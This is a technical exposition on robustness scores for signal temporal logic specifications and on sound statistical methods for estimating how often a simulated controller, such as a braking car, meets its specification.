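$$\eta=\begin{cases}\sqrt[m]{\prod_i(1+\eta_i)}-1 & \text{if every }\eta_i>0,\\[4pt] \frac1m\sum_i\min(\eta_i,0) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

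The upper line is a geometric mean and the lower one an arithmetic mean, hence the name arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) robustness. "Always" applies the same rule to the samples in its window, and "or" and "eventually" use its mirror image. Under "and", two clauses at 0.2 score 0.2, while one at 0.2 and one at 1 score 0.55. The score for "eventually" is now higher when the condition holds for longer. A signal that exceeds its threshold by 0.5 at all four samples scores 0.5, while one that does so at a single sample scores 0.125. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) replaces the sums over samples with integrals, though someone must still specify the signal between samples.

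AGM robustness is sound, but its value does not measure how large a perturbation a run can tolerate. In an example from Mehdipour and colleagues, a run with clauses at 0.2 and 1 scores 0.55, yet lowering the first clause's value by slightly more than 0.2 makes the run fail. This contradicts their claim that a perturbation up to the size of the score leaves the verdict unchanged. The score also jumps at the boundary. If one clause stays at 1 while the other falls towards 0, the score approaches 0.41 and then drops to 0. In a noise test on one simple simulated robot, controls chosen to maximise AGM robustness failed in 41% of runs, compared with 58% for controls chosen with a smooth approximation of the minimum. This result supports using AGM robustness to design controllers, but it does not justify reporting its values as margins.

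The usual smooth approximations are

$$\min(a_1,\dots,a_m)\approx-\frac1\beta\ln\sum_i e^{-\beta a_i},\qquad \max(a_1,\dots,a_m)\approx\frac1\beta\ln\sum_i e^{\beta a_i}.$$

A larger β brings the log-sum-exp approximations closer to the true minimum and maximum, but at any finite β they can give the wrong sign. With β = 10, the conjunction of two clauses that each pass by 0.05 scores about −0.02. Worse, an "eventually" over five samples that all fail by 0.1 scores about +0.06, so a failed run counts as a pass.

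*A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) removes the false passes by replacing the approximate maximum with one that never exceeds the true maximum, a weighted average:

$$\max(a_1,\dots,a_m)\approx\frac{\sum_i a_i e^{\beta a_i}}{\sum_i e^{\beta a_i}}.$$

For the five failing samples this correctly gives −0.1. A positive score now proves that the run passed, but a negative score does not prove that it failed. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls the missing guarantee reverse-soundness and shows that the basic approximations provide neither guarantee except in the limit of infinite β.

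Uzun and colleagues obtain both halves and smoothness. In its simplest setting, and ignoring a tiny constant, their "and" is the geometric mean of the margins if all clauses pass. If any fail, it is minus the root mean square of the margins, with passing clauses counted as 0. For the two clauses of the worked run, it gives √(1.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.49, or 0.24 with the smaller gap. Unlike AGM robustness, it falls continuously to 0 as either margin does. However, 0.49 is again larger than the disturbance that would break the speed clause.

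Singh and Saha (2022), in *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning*, give up soundness entirely, arguing that a reward for training a controller does not need it. A test does need soundness, because it uses the sign of the robustness value to decide whether a run satisfies the specification.

### Scoring one clause at a time

QB-Robustness avoids comparing margins at all. The name combines "quantitative" and "Boolean": the program computes a numerical margin for one chosen clause and only a pass or fail for the others. If φₖ is the chosen clause and ψ stands for the rest, then

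$$\text{QB}(\varphi_k\wedge\psi)=\begin{cases}\text{QB}(\varphi_k)&\text{if }\psi\text{ holds},\\-\infty&\text{if not,}\end{cases}\qquad \text{QB}(\varphi_k\vee\psi)=\begin{cases}+\infty&\text{if }\psi\text{ holds},\\ \text{QB}(\varphi_k)&\text{if not.}\end{cases}$$

In the worked run, choosing the gap clause gives a robustness value of 1.2, which falls to 0.3 when the car stops closer, and choosing the speed clause gives 0.2. In the gear example, choosing the speed clause shows the speed approaching 130. Any choice gives the correct sign, and the units of one clause can't affect another.

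The drawback is that a person or program must choose the clause. The score also jumps to infinity when the verdict on another clause changes, and within the chosen clause "always" still takes its value from the single worst moment. The definition covers "until" only in the special cases of "always" and "eventually".

| Score | Sound | Smooth | Sensitive to every clause of an "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
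| Minimum and maximum, scaled or not | yes | no | no, only the smallest margin |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | yes | no, it jumps at the pass-fail boundary | yes in a passing run; only the failing clauses in a failing one |
| Basic smooth minimum and maximum | no | yes | barely, unless margins are close |
| Smooth version from 2020 | only for positive scores | yes | barely, unless margins are close |
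| Generalised mean (Uzun and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes in a passing run; only the failing clauses in a failing one |
| QB-Robustness | yes | no | one chosen margin, plus the others' verdicts |

### Why no "and" has every desirable property

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, asked how good an "and" could be in principle. They listed six properties:

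- Soundness: the sign gives the verdict.
- Idempotence and commutativity: clauses that all have the same margin score that margin, and the order of clauses does not matter.
- Weak smoothness: the score is continuous, and its gradient is continuous wherever a single clause has the smallest margin.
- Shadow-lifting: if all clauses have the same non-zero margin, raising any one of them raises the score.
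- Boundedness: the score lies between the smallest and the largest margin.
- Scale invariance: multiplying all margins by the same positive number multiplies the score by it.

They ask only for weak smoothness because an "and" that is smooth everywhere can't be both sound and idempotent. If one margin is 0 and the other is positive, soundness and continuity force the score to be 0. So when both margins are 0, raising either one alone leaves the score at 0. A smooth function with that property also has a slope of 0 at that point when both margins rise together, but idempotence requires a slope of 1. The generalised mean of Uzun and colleagues is smooth everywhere and sound, so it can't be idempotent. With their constant, two clauses at 0.2 score 0.1999.

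Varnai and Dimarogonas construct an "and" operator with all six properties, but they prove that no such operator can be monotone, so improving one clause must sometimes lower the score. In their example, one clause is fixed at −1 while the other, ρ, rises from −1. The score starts at −1 by idempotence and at first rises because of shadow-lifting, but it must return to −1 as ρ grows without limit.

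The reason can be seen from a clause that barely fails, with margin −ε, beside one with margin 1. As the first margin crosses 0, soundness makes the score cross 0 too. Boundedness keeps the score from falling below the smaller margin, so the score's slope in the first margin is at least 1 just above the crossing and at most 1 just below it. Smoothness then makes the slope exactly 1 at the crossing, so the score of (−ε, 1) is about −ε for small ε. By scale invariance, multiplying both margins by 1/ε multiplies the score by 1/ε, so the score of (−1, 1/ε) is about −1. The second margin, 1/ε, grows without limit as ε shrinks.

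With the setting from their simulations, their operator gives a score of −1 at ρ = −1, about −0.92 at ρ = −0.6, −0.97 at ρ = 0 and −0.998 at ρ = 1. A run whose second clause passes comfortably (ρ = 1) thus scores worse than one in which both clauses fail (ρ = −0.6). That may be acceptable in training, where the operator satisfied the task 20–25% faster than the minimum in successful runs, but it would be hard to defend in a test report. The ordinary minimum lacks shadow-lifting but is monotone, which matters more in a test. Scale invariance would not have solved the units problem either, because it concerns a factor common to all margins, and a change from metres to centimetres affects only one.

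### Brackets, counts and groups

Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Algebraic Framework for Quantitative Semantics of Spatio-Temporal Logic with Graph Operators*, treat the choice of score as a choice of algebra. Their "or" and "and" are abstract operations that must obey laws such as associativity, so brackets do not affect the result. True and false with the usual logic form one such algebra, and real numbers with maximum and minimum form another. The paper's soundness proofs rely on monotonicity, which the operator of Varnai and Dimarogonas lacks.

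Robustness measures that average over clauses are not associative, because shadow-lifting rules out associativity. Under AGM robustness, a conjunction of three clauses at 0.2, 1 and 1 scores 0.69, but it scores 0.55 if the two clauses at 1 are grouped first. Two logically equivalent specifications can therefore give different scores for the same run.

Paul and colleagues developed the framework for groups of robots or satellites, where taking the minimum discards even more information. If each drone needs at least three suitable neighbours, the minimum-and-maximum score depends on the third-best neighbour, so having a fourth or fifth doesn't raise the score. If nine agents have margins of 10 and one has −0.01, the group scores −0.01. Their framework can track several quantities separately, such as a margin and the set of agents that qualify, instead of combining them into one number.

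### Reporting scores

The same approach works for a single car. A report should give each clause's margin separately, with its unit and when it occurred. Here the margins are 1.2 metres and 0.2 metres per second, both at second 4. The program already computes these numbers for the combined score, so reporting them needs no extra computation, and readers would immediately see the smaller gap of 2.3 metres. The sign of the combined score is still useful.

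If testers need a single number for ranking, they should fix the scale of every predicate, the sampling interval and any smoothing constant before the first run. Otherwise, after seeing the results, they could make either run A or run B in the first table rank higher by choosing the unit for speed.

Scores from different formulas are not comparable, even when both formulas use the plain minimum. Adding a clause with "and" or lengthening the window for "always" can lower the score but never raise it, while lengthening the window for "eventually" can raise it but never lower it. The same drive can therefore score lower against a specification with twenty clauses than against one with two.

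## How many runs are needed, and what they show

Testers can estimate how often the braking car meets its specification using only the sign of each run's robustness value, counting zero as a violation. If they draw the runs independently from the test distribution, each run passes with the satisfaction probability *p*, and *N* runs behave like *N* tosses of a biased coin.

### The Okamoto bound

As before, *A* is the number of runs that pass. In 1959 the statistician Okamoto put a limit on the probability that the estimate *A*/*N* is too high by ε or more. Write *X* for the result of one run, 1 for a pass and 0 for a violation, and take any positive number *s*. The estimate is too high by at least ε exactly when e^(*s*(*A* − *Np*)) is at least e^(*sN*ε). By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches a given level with a probability of at most its mean divided by that level.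 Because the runs are independent, the mean here is a product of *N* equal factors:

$$\text{Prob}\left(\tfrac{A}{N}-p\ge\varepsilon\right)\le e^{-sN\varepsilon}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(X-p)}\big]\Big)^N.$$

The logarithm of that factor is 0 at *s* = 0 and has slope 0 there. Its second derivative is always the variance of some variable that takes only the values 0 and 1, and such a variance never exceeds 1/4. The logarithm is therefore at most *s*²/8. Choosing *s* = 4ε then makes the right-hand side as small as possible, e^(−2*N*ε²). The same limit holds for estimates that are too low, so an error of ε or more in either direction has a probability of at most 2e^(−2*N*ε²). This is no more than δ when

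$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence and an error of 0.01, the formula gives 18,445 runs. Hoeffding later extended the result to averages of any bounded quantity, which is why many papers call it the Hoeffding bound.

The bound gives more runs than necessary for good controllers because it allows for the largest possible variance, 1/4, which occurs at *p* = 0.5. At *p* = 0.97 the variance is 0.029, less than an eighth as large.

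### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Clopper and Pearson avoided the bound by working with the exact probabilities of the coin. Given *A* passes in *N* runs, the lower end of their interval is the value of *p* at which *A* or more passes would have a probability of only δ/2. The upper end is the value at which *A* or fewer passes would have that probability. In terms of quantiles of the Beta distribution, the interval is

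$$\Big[\,B\big(\tfrac{\delta}{2};\,A,\,N-A+1\big),\;\;B\big(1-\tfrac{\delta}{2};\,A+1,\,N-A\big)\Big],$$

where *B*(*q*; *a*, *b*) is the *q*-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. If every run passes, the upper end is 1, and if none does, the lower end is 0.

The interval lies entirely above the true *p* only if the number of passes falls in an upper tail with probability at most δ/2, and entirely below it only if the number falls in the matching lower tail. It therefore misses *p* with probability at most δ, whatever *p* is. Statisticians call it the "exact" interval, but Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft point out in *What Are the Odds?* (2024) that it contains *p* with probability greater than 1 − δ for many values of *p*.

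*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods. For 95% confidence and an error of 0.01, Clopper-Pearson needs at most 9,701 runs, about half as many as Okamoto's method. It needs the most when half of the runs pass. The difference between the methods is larger for a controller that passes most of its runs. If 970 of 1,000 approaches pass, Okamoto's interval is 0.927 to 1 and Clopper-Pearson's is 0.957 to 0.980.

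### Intervals that miss too often

A statistical method is sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level, for every possible *p*. (This is a different property from the soundness of a robustness value, which concerns the sign of one run's score.) The interval in most textbooks, the Wald interval, is not sound. It approximates the coin by a bell curve:

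$$\frac{A}{N}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{A}{N}\left(1-\frac{A}{N}\right)}.$$

If every run passes, the square root is 0 and the interval shrinks to the single point 1, which would mean the car never fails. But a car that fails on average once in 1,000 approaches passes all 1,000 runs 37% of the time, so the nominal 95% interval misses the true value in more than a third of campaigns.

Several refinements, such as the Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals, reach the stated confidence level only on average over all values of *p*, so good coverage in the middle of the range can offset poor coverage near 0 and 1. This makes them poorly suited to safety tests, because any controller worth testing has a satisfaction probability close to 1. Even specialists have had trouble deciding which methods are sound. Meggendorfer and two colleagues listed Wilson's interval with a continuity correction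 as sound, but a later paper by Budde and colleagues, with all three as coauthors, reported that its coverage is too low at high confidence levels when *p* is near 0 or 1.

Testers can also make a sound interval unsound by using it to decide when to stop. Suppose they want a 90% interval no wider than 0.1, compute the Clopper-Pearson interval after every run, and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. If the first 29 runs are clean, they stop and report a violation probability of at most 9.8%. If exactly one of the first 45 runs is a violation and it comes among the first 29, they stop at run 45 and report at most 10.1%. When the true violation probability is 10.2%, these outcomes have probabilities of 4.4% and 2.6%, so the reported bound is too low in 7% of campaigns, although a 90% interval should err on that side in at most 5%. The interval is narrowest when almost every run is clean, so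 the rule tends to stop when the car has been lucky. Budde and colleagues calculated that, for the same settings, the coverage falls below 90% for some values of *p*.

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, show that anyone who keeps recomputing a standard confidence interval indefinitely will, with probability 1, eventually get one that excludes the true value. They found that six of seven earlier methods for systems with both random behaviour and open choices reuse the full confidence level each time they recompute the interval, which invalidates the methods' correctness proofs.

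Such mistakes are common in SMC tools. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of eleven. Eight could estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, and five of those used a sound method, though three of the five relied on the Okamoto bound, which requires more runs than necessary. Ten could choose the number of runs to reach a requested accuracy, but only two did so soundly, both with the Okamoto bound. PRISM's default was unsound in both settings. UPPAAL SMC used Clopper-Pearson correctly for a fixed number of runs, but to reach a requested accuracy it stopped once the confidence interval was narrow enough, which is unsound.

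Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper-Pearson for both purposes. When the user requests an accuracy, the tool should first compute the worst-case number of runs and then carry out all of them. Testing in two steps can take fewer runs. If 970 of 1,000 pilot runs pass, testers can use 1 percentage point of their 5% error allowance to conclude that *p* is above 0.95. About 2,100 fresh runs are then enough to estimate *p* to within 0.01, using the remaining 4 points. The total is 3,100 runs, less than a third of the worst-case 9,701.

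### Two results of 1,000 runs

Suppose the braking car completes 1,000 approaches without a violation. If its violation probability is *q*, the probability of this result is (1 − *q*)^1000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *q* = 0.30%, so the testers can state with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most about 0.3%. Since −ln 0.05 is about 3, the limit after *N* runs without a violation is about 3/*N*. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval has a slightly higher upper limit, 0.37%, because it allots half of the 5% error to the lower limit, which is 0 anyway. Testers should decide which of the two upper limits to report before they see the results.

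If three of the 1,000 runs instead violate the specification, the estimated violation probability is 0.3%, equal to the upper limit in the clean campaign. The two-sided 95% interval is about 0.06% to 0.87%, so the true rate could be nearly three times the estimate or about a fifth of it.

To rule out a violation probability above one in a million with 95% confidence, testers need about 3 million runs without a violation. At 10 seconds each, that is almost a year of simulated driving. A plan that tolerates one violation needs about 4.7 million runs. The Okamoto bound is impractical here because it requires about 1.5 trillion runs for an error of one in a million. Later methods reduce the number of runs by making failures more frequent in simulation and correcting the estimate to account for this.

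### Wald's sequential test

Often the testers don't need an estimate, only a decision on whether the car is good enough. For this, Younes and Simmons brought into SMC the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. Testers use it after every run to decide whether to continue, and its error limits account for this repeated checking.

The testers first choose two satisfaction probabilities, for example 0.999, which they would gladly accept, and 0.99, which they want to reject. They also limit the probability of each wrong decision, here to 5%. After each run, the program compares how probable the results so far would be under the two values. A pass is 0.999/0.99 times as probable for the better car, and a violation only 0.001/0.01, or a tenth, as probable. Taking logarithms turns the products into a running score. After *A* passes and *V* violations, it is

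$$\Lambda=A\ln\frac{0.999}{0.99}+V\ln\frac{0.001}{0.01}\approx0.00905\,A-2.303\,V.$$

The program accepts 0.999 when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.944, accepts 0.99 when it falls to −2.944, and otherwise starts another run. If no run violates the specification, the score crosses the upper limit at run 326. Each violation lowers the score by about as much as 254 passes raise it.

| Violations so far | Accept 0.999 once the passes reach | Accept 0.99 if the passes number at most |
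|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | never |
| 1 | 580 | never |
| 2 | 835 | 183 |
| 3 | 1,089 | 437 |

For a car with a satisfaction probability of 0.999, the sequential test ends after 326 runs without a violation in 72% of campaigns. A fixed-length test with the same error limits needs 628 runs and allows at most two violations. The sequential test also stops early for bad cars.

Wald's stopping limits are slightly approximate. They keep the sum of the two error probabilities within the total the testers allowed, but one error probability can slightly exceed its own limit, here reaching at most 5.3%. Legay and Delahaye repeat an example by Younes with error limits of 20% and 10%, where the errors could in theory reach 22.2% and 12.5%. In 10,000 simulated tests, the error rates were 17.5% and 8.2%. Legay and Delahaye's overview prints the acceptance rule the wrong way round, which matters to anyone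 programming the test from it. With the ratio as they define it, a large value supports the lower probability.

Accepting 0.999 is evidence that the car is better than 0.99, not that it reaches 0.999, because the 5% limit applies to cars at 0.99 or below. A fixed campaign of 326 clean runs would show that the violation probability is below about 0.9%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take nearly 3,000 clean runs.

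### Close to the threshold

The indifference region is the range between 0.99 and 0.999, where the testers have agreed to accept either answer. For a car at 0.995, the test may go either way, and its error limits don't apply. Testers can make the region smaller, but they will need more runs.

*On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2014) shows that every test has a drawback when the true probability is close to the threshold. Wald's test can exceed its error limit. A test that uses a fixed number of runs and checks whether the confidence interval contains the threshold stays within its error limit, but may end without a decision. A few other sequential tests always reach a decision and stay within the limit, but they need an enormous number of runs in close cases. As of 2014, no model-checking tool had implemented any of them.

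They also calculate how many more runs a narrower region requires. With a threshold of 0.5 and error limits of 5%, a fixed test based on the Okamoto bound needs 600 runs if it must decide only for probabilities at least 0.1 from the threshold. It needs 9,587 runs for a distance of 0.025 and 59,915 for 0.01.

For a safety test, an inconclusive result seems better than an unreliable one. If the testers still use Wald's test, they should set the lower probability at a level they could defend as acceptable, since a car whose probability is just above it may well pass.

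### Bayesian model checking

*Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification* (Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke, 2013) starts from a prior, a probability distribution for what the testers believe about *p* before the first run. It uses Beta distributions because they are simple to update. After *A* passes and *V* violations, a Beta prior with parameters *a* and *b* becomes a Beta distribution with parameters *a* + *A* and *b* + *V*. The prior is uniform when *a* = *b* = 1.

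Their first algorithm tests whether *p* is above a threshold. After each run it computes the Bayes factor, which is how much the results so far have multiplied the odds that *p* is above the threshold. It stops when the Bayes factor exceeds a chosen number *T* or falls below 1/*T*. The second algorithm estimates *p* and continues until an interval of the requested width contains *p* with the requested probability under the updated distribution. Unlike a confidence level, this is the probability that the particular interval contains *p*, and it can be computed because the testers supplied a prior.

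Zuliani and colleagues applied both to a simulated fuel controller with random faults in three sensors. The engine's fuel flow was not to stay at zero for a full second during the first 100 seconds. For an interval of ±0.01 at 99%, the estimation algorithm with a uniform prior needed 227 runs when the satisfaction probability was near 0.996, but 15,205 when it was near 0.36. The two-sided Okamoto bound requires 26,492 in either case. (Their own comparison gives 23,026, the figure for an error in one direction only.)

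The choice of prior affected how many runs the tests needed. At one setting of the fault rates, with a threshold of 0.9 and *T* = 1,000, the program needed 710 runs with a uniform prior and 255 with a prior that was based on an earlier estimate and concentrated near the true value.

Zuliani and colleagues prove that the probability of a wrong decision is at most 1/*T* for any prior. Reijsbergen and colleagues warn that the prior affects a Bayesian test's correctness as well as its speed. Both are right, because the bound applies to the error probability averaged over the possible values of *p*, weighted by the prior. For a car whose *p* is just below the threshold, the test can be wrong far more often than once in *T* campaigns.

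Zuliani and colleagues consider a uniform prior adequate in practice and expect the runs to outweigh a moderately wrong prior. This holds when there are many runs relative to the strength of the prior. After 1,000 clean runs, a uniform prior again gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the violation probability, while a prior equivalent to 9,000 earlier clean runs gives 0.03%. If engineers have retrained the network since those 9,000 runs, the new car's results do not support the lower figure. A report that uses an informative prior should therefore also give the result for a uniform one.

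### Testing more than once

All of these guarantees assume that the testers fixed the procedure in advance and applied it once to one controller. Engineers usually train several networks and keep the best, or retrain after a failure and test again.

Suppose a team has 20 candidate networks, each with a violation probability of 0.3%, and tests each on its own 1,000 runs. Each network has a 5% chance of showing no violations, but the chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is 64%. If the team picks such a network and reports its violation probability as below 0.3% with 95% confidence, it overstates its confidence, because the 95% applies to a network chosen before the runs.

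The simplest correction is to use the first runs only to choose a network, then test that network on 1,000 fresh runs. Alternatively, the team can divide the 5% error allowance among the 20 candidates, 0.25% each. All 20 limits then hold together with 95% confidence, so the team can pick any network. The same limit now requires 2,000 clean runs from the chosen network instead of 1,000. Since the team doesn't know beforehand which network it will choose, it must run each one 2,000 times, for a total of 40,000 runs, compared with 21,000 for the first correction. *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) divides the allowance this way for prediction models. The shares can be unequal, but the testers must fix them before the evaluation begins.

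Once engineers retrain a network to fix test failures, they can't reuse the same starting conditions to support a confidence statement about the new network. Suppose the car commits three violations in 1,000 runs, the engineers add those three approaches to the training data, and the new network passes all 1,000 of the original starting conditions. It may have learned only those three approaches. The original conditions are no longer a random sample for testing this network, because the engineers changed it in response to them. They are still useful as a regression test, which checks that known failures have gone.

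Fresh runs for every version solve only part of this. If retraining achieves nothing and each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one of ten versions will pass with a probability of 40%. The remedy is again to divide the allowance, this time over attempts whose number nobody knows in advance. Attempt *k* can have the share 0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)), because these shares add up to 0.05 however long the series continues. To pass, a version must then complete the following number of fresh runs without a violation, if the aim is to show a violation probability below 0.3%:

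| Attempt | Share of the error allowance | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1,228 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 1,594 |
| 3 | 0.42% | 1,825 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,562 |

Without the correction, each attempt would need 998 clean runs. Kueffner and colleagues study such divisions for repeated looks at a single system and find that shrinking the share by a constant factor each time, such as by half, is worse in the long run. With halving, the tenth attempt would need 3,305 clean runs.

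For repeated looks at an unchanged controller, they recommend confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, all contain the true value. Testers can then check the results after every run and stop whenever they like. One construction tests each candidate value of *p*. Before each run, the program predicts the chance of a pass from the earlier runs. After the run, it divides the probability it gave the actual result by that result's probability under the candidate value, and multiplies the ratio into a running product. If the candidate is the true value, each ratio averages 1, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The 95% interval consists of the candidates whose product has stayed below 20.

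If the predictions start from a uniform distribution, 1,000 runs without a violation give an upper limit of about 1% on the violation probability, compared with 0.3% for a single planned check. Starting from a distribution equivalent to about 100 earlier passes lowers the limit to 0.54%. A badly chosen starting distribution only widens these intervals and, unlike a badly chosen Bayesian prior, does not make them unsound. *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* (Wu and Kawai, 2025) reviews many other rules that let the results determine the number of runs.

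### Correlated runs

Zuliani and colleagues say the runs must be independent and drawn from the same distribution. Testers can break this condition without noticing. To save time, they might load 50 combinations of road and weather and simulate 20 approaches in each. In the extreme case, all 20 approaches in a combination succeed or fail together, so the 1,000 runs contain only 50 independent results. If no run violates the specification, the 95% upper limit on the violation probability is then 5.8%, instead of the 0.3% that 1,000 independent runs would give. Cutting one long drive into 10-second pieces also makes the runs dependent, as does a simulator that carries wet brakes or an old random seed over from one run to the next.

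The best correction is to redraw every condition for each run. If that is impractical, testers can count each combination as a single result that passes only if all its runs pass. The resulting limit of 5.8% is valid however strongly the runs are correlated, because the probability that a randomly chosen run fails can't exceed the probability that its combination contains a failure. For a fixed number of runs, it is therefore better to test many combinations with a few approaches each than a few combinations with many approaches each.

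Testing two controllers from the same starting conditions leaves each controller's runs independent of one another and makes the comparison between the controllers more precise.

Running simulations in parallel can also introduce a bias. *Improvements in Statistical Model Checking* (Parmentier, 2025) sets out the conditions for avoiding it. For example, a collision ends a run early, so if 100 machines report results as they finish and a sequential test counts them in that order, collisions arrive before successful stops and the test may reject a good car. Counting the results in the order the runs started removes this problem.

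## Judging the spread of margins, not only the pass rate

Suppose two braking controllers each violate the gap clause in 3% of approaches. Controller A always stops close to the limit. Its margin is 0.2 metres when it passes and −0.1 metres when it fails. Controller B normally stops 5 metres away, a margin of 3 metres, but it hits the other car in 2% of approaches and stops half a metre too close in 1%. (A collision has a margin of −2 metres at any speed, because the gap can't be smaller than zero.)

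The pass rate hides this difference, but the robustness distribution shows it. This is the probability distribution of the scores of runs drawn from the test distribution. Testers who score every run already have a sample from it, but they often keep only the sign of each score. *SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes a tool that computes a robustness value for every sampled trace but reports only the share above zero, with a Wilson interval.

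### The average score and the pass rate

Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2013) defined this distribution in *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* and studied it in two biological models. The first, the Schlögl system, has four chemical reactions that change the number of molecules of one substance. Runs that start from the same number, 247, settle by chance at either a low or a high stable level. The specification required the number to stay at 300 or more for 15 time units, starting at some moment in the first 10. About 46% of 10,000 runs satisfied it.

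A system that hovers around 300 could have the same pass rate. The scores rule this out, because they form two separate groups, with an average of about 170 for the passing runs and −240 for the failing ones. The overall mean, −53, lies between the groups and describes neither. If a score of exactly 0 has probability zero, the mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho]=p\,\mathbb{E}[\rho\mid\rho>0]+(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[\rho\mid\rho<0],$$

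where *p* is the satisfaction probability.

The mean usually rises with the pass rate. Bartocci and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the two when they varied the threshold between 50 and 600, and 0.97 when they varied the speed of one reaction. But the mean can be positive even when most runs fail. By the equation, if controller B kept its 3-metre margin in every passing run and collided in every failing one, its mean would stay positive until 60% of approaches ended in a collision.

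Bartocci and colleagues tuned the Schlögl system by searching for the reaction speed with the highest mean score, with a penalty if the satisfaction probability fell below 0.75. Each search used about 3,400 runs and ended close to the highest speed allowed. At that speed, the low level disappeared, every run passed, and the mean score rose to 349.

The second model, the Repressilator, is a genetic clock in which three genes each suppress the next in a loop, making protein levels rise and fall. The specification set limits on the height and timing of these swings. About 35% of runs passed, and the mean score was −26. A score of −50 could come from swings that were too small or from an irregular rhythm, so the distribution showed how badly runs failed without identifying the cause.

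### Quantiles and tail averages

Besides the mean, four quantities are in common use:

- The probability of satisfying the specification by at least a chosen margin *m*, P(ρ ≥ *m*).
- The *t*-quantile, *Q*ₜ, the smallest value *v* for which P(ρ ≤ *v*) is at least *t*. Roughly, a share *t* of runs score *v* or less.
- Value-at-risk, which is the name for such a quantile when it describes the bad tail.
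- Conditional value-at-risk, the average score over the worst share *t* of runs.

With *v* = *Q*ₜ and *P* = P(ρ < *v*), the last of these is

$$\text{CVaR}_t=\frac1t\Big(P\cdot\mathbb{E}[\rho\mid\rho<v]+(t-P)\,v\Big).$$

The second term is there because many runs may share the score *v*, and only some of them belong to the worst share *t*.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | 97% | 97% |
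| Probability of a margin of at least 1 m | 0% | 97% |
| Mean | 0.19 m | 2.87 m |
| 5% quantile | 0.2 m | 3 m |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0.02 m | 0.3 m |
| 1% quantile | −0.1 m | −2 m |
| Average of the worst 1% | −0.1 m | −2 m |

Controller B looks better in the table until the row for the worst 1% of runs, which are all collisions. Its 5% quantile is 3 metres, the same as if it never failed, because a quantile does not depend on how low the scores below it are. The average of the worst 5% includes the collisions, which make up two-fifths of those runs, but normal stops keep it positive. A near miss and a crash have the same effect on the probability of a 1-metre margin. For a test concerned with collisions, the tail therefore has to be no larger than the share of collisions that would matter.

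Papers on risk often reverse the sign of the robustness value ρ. Lindemann and colleagues, who scored the paths of the hospital robot, compute the risk of −ρ, so higher numbers are worse. Their value-at-risk at level 0.95 corresponds to minus the 5% quantile of ρ. A result of −1 is good, because it means the robustness value is above 1 with a probability of 95%. Comparing papers therefore requires checking both the sign and whether the level counts from the good end or the bad end of the distribution.

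### A band around the whole distribution

The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the sampling error for every threshold at once. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability of a score of *x* or less, and let F̂(*x*) be the share of the *N* runs with such a score. Then

$$\text{Prob}\Big(\sup_x|\hat F(x)-F(x)|>\Delta\Big)\le\delta,\qquad \Delta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

For 1,000 runs at 95% confidence, the half-width Δ is about 0.043, the same as the Okamoto bound gives for a single pass rate. If 880 of the runs have a gap margin of at least 1 metre, the probability of such a margin is between 0.837 and 0.923, even if the testers chose the 1-metre threshold after seeing the results. If they fixed it beforehand, they can use the narrower Clopper-Pearson interval, which is about 0.86 to 0.90.

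The band also gives limits on quantiles. With 1,000 runs, the 5% quantile lies between the 8th-lowest and the 93rd-lowest score. The band gives no lower limit for the 1% quantile, because the true share of runs below a given score may be 4.3 percentage points higher than the observed share, so more than 1% of runs could score below the lowest observed score. Getting a lower limit for the 1% quantile requires a half-width below 0.01, which takes at least 18,445 runs.

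Lindemann and colleagues used this band, at a 99.9% confidence level, to test a hospital robot in uncertain surroundings. For each of six paths, they drew the positions of the two forbidden areas at random 6,500 times. Four of the paths had tied at 0.25 on the fixed map. After the sign was switched back, the lower limits on the 5% quantile were about 0.12 for path 3 and 0.25 for paths 4, 5 and 6. The lower limits on the 2.5% quantile separated those last three paths, at 0.249 for path 6, 0.19 for path 4 and 0.149 for path 5.

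They concluded that path 6 is preferable to path 4, and path 4 to path 5. This ranking is uncertain. With a half-width of 0.024, the lower limit on the 2.5% quantile is the sixth-lowest of the 6,500 scores. The upper limits for all three paths are about 0.25, so the intervals overlap and the true quantiles may be equal.

### One quantile chosen in advance

Testers who need only one quantile, and choose it before the runs, need far fewer runs. For example, the lowest of 299 scores is a 95% lower confidence limit on the 1% quantile. The calculation is the same as for a campaign without violations, except that the threshold is the lowest score instead of 0. The limit is wrong only if all 299 runs score above the quantile, which has a probability of at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 0.05.

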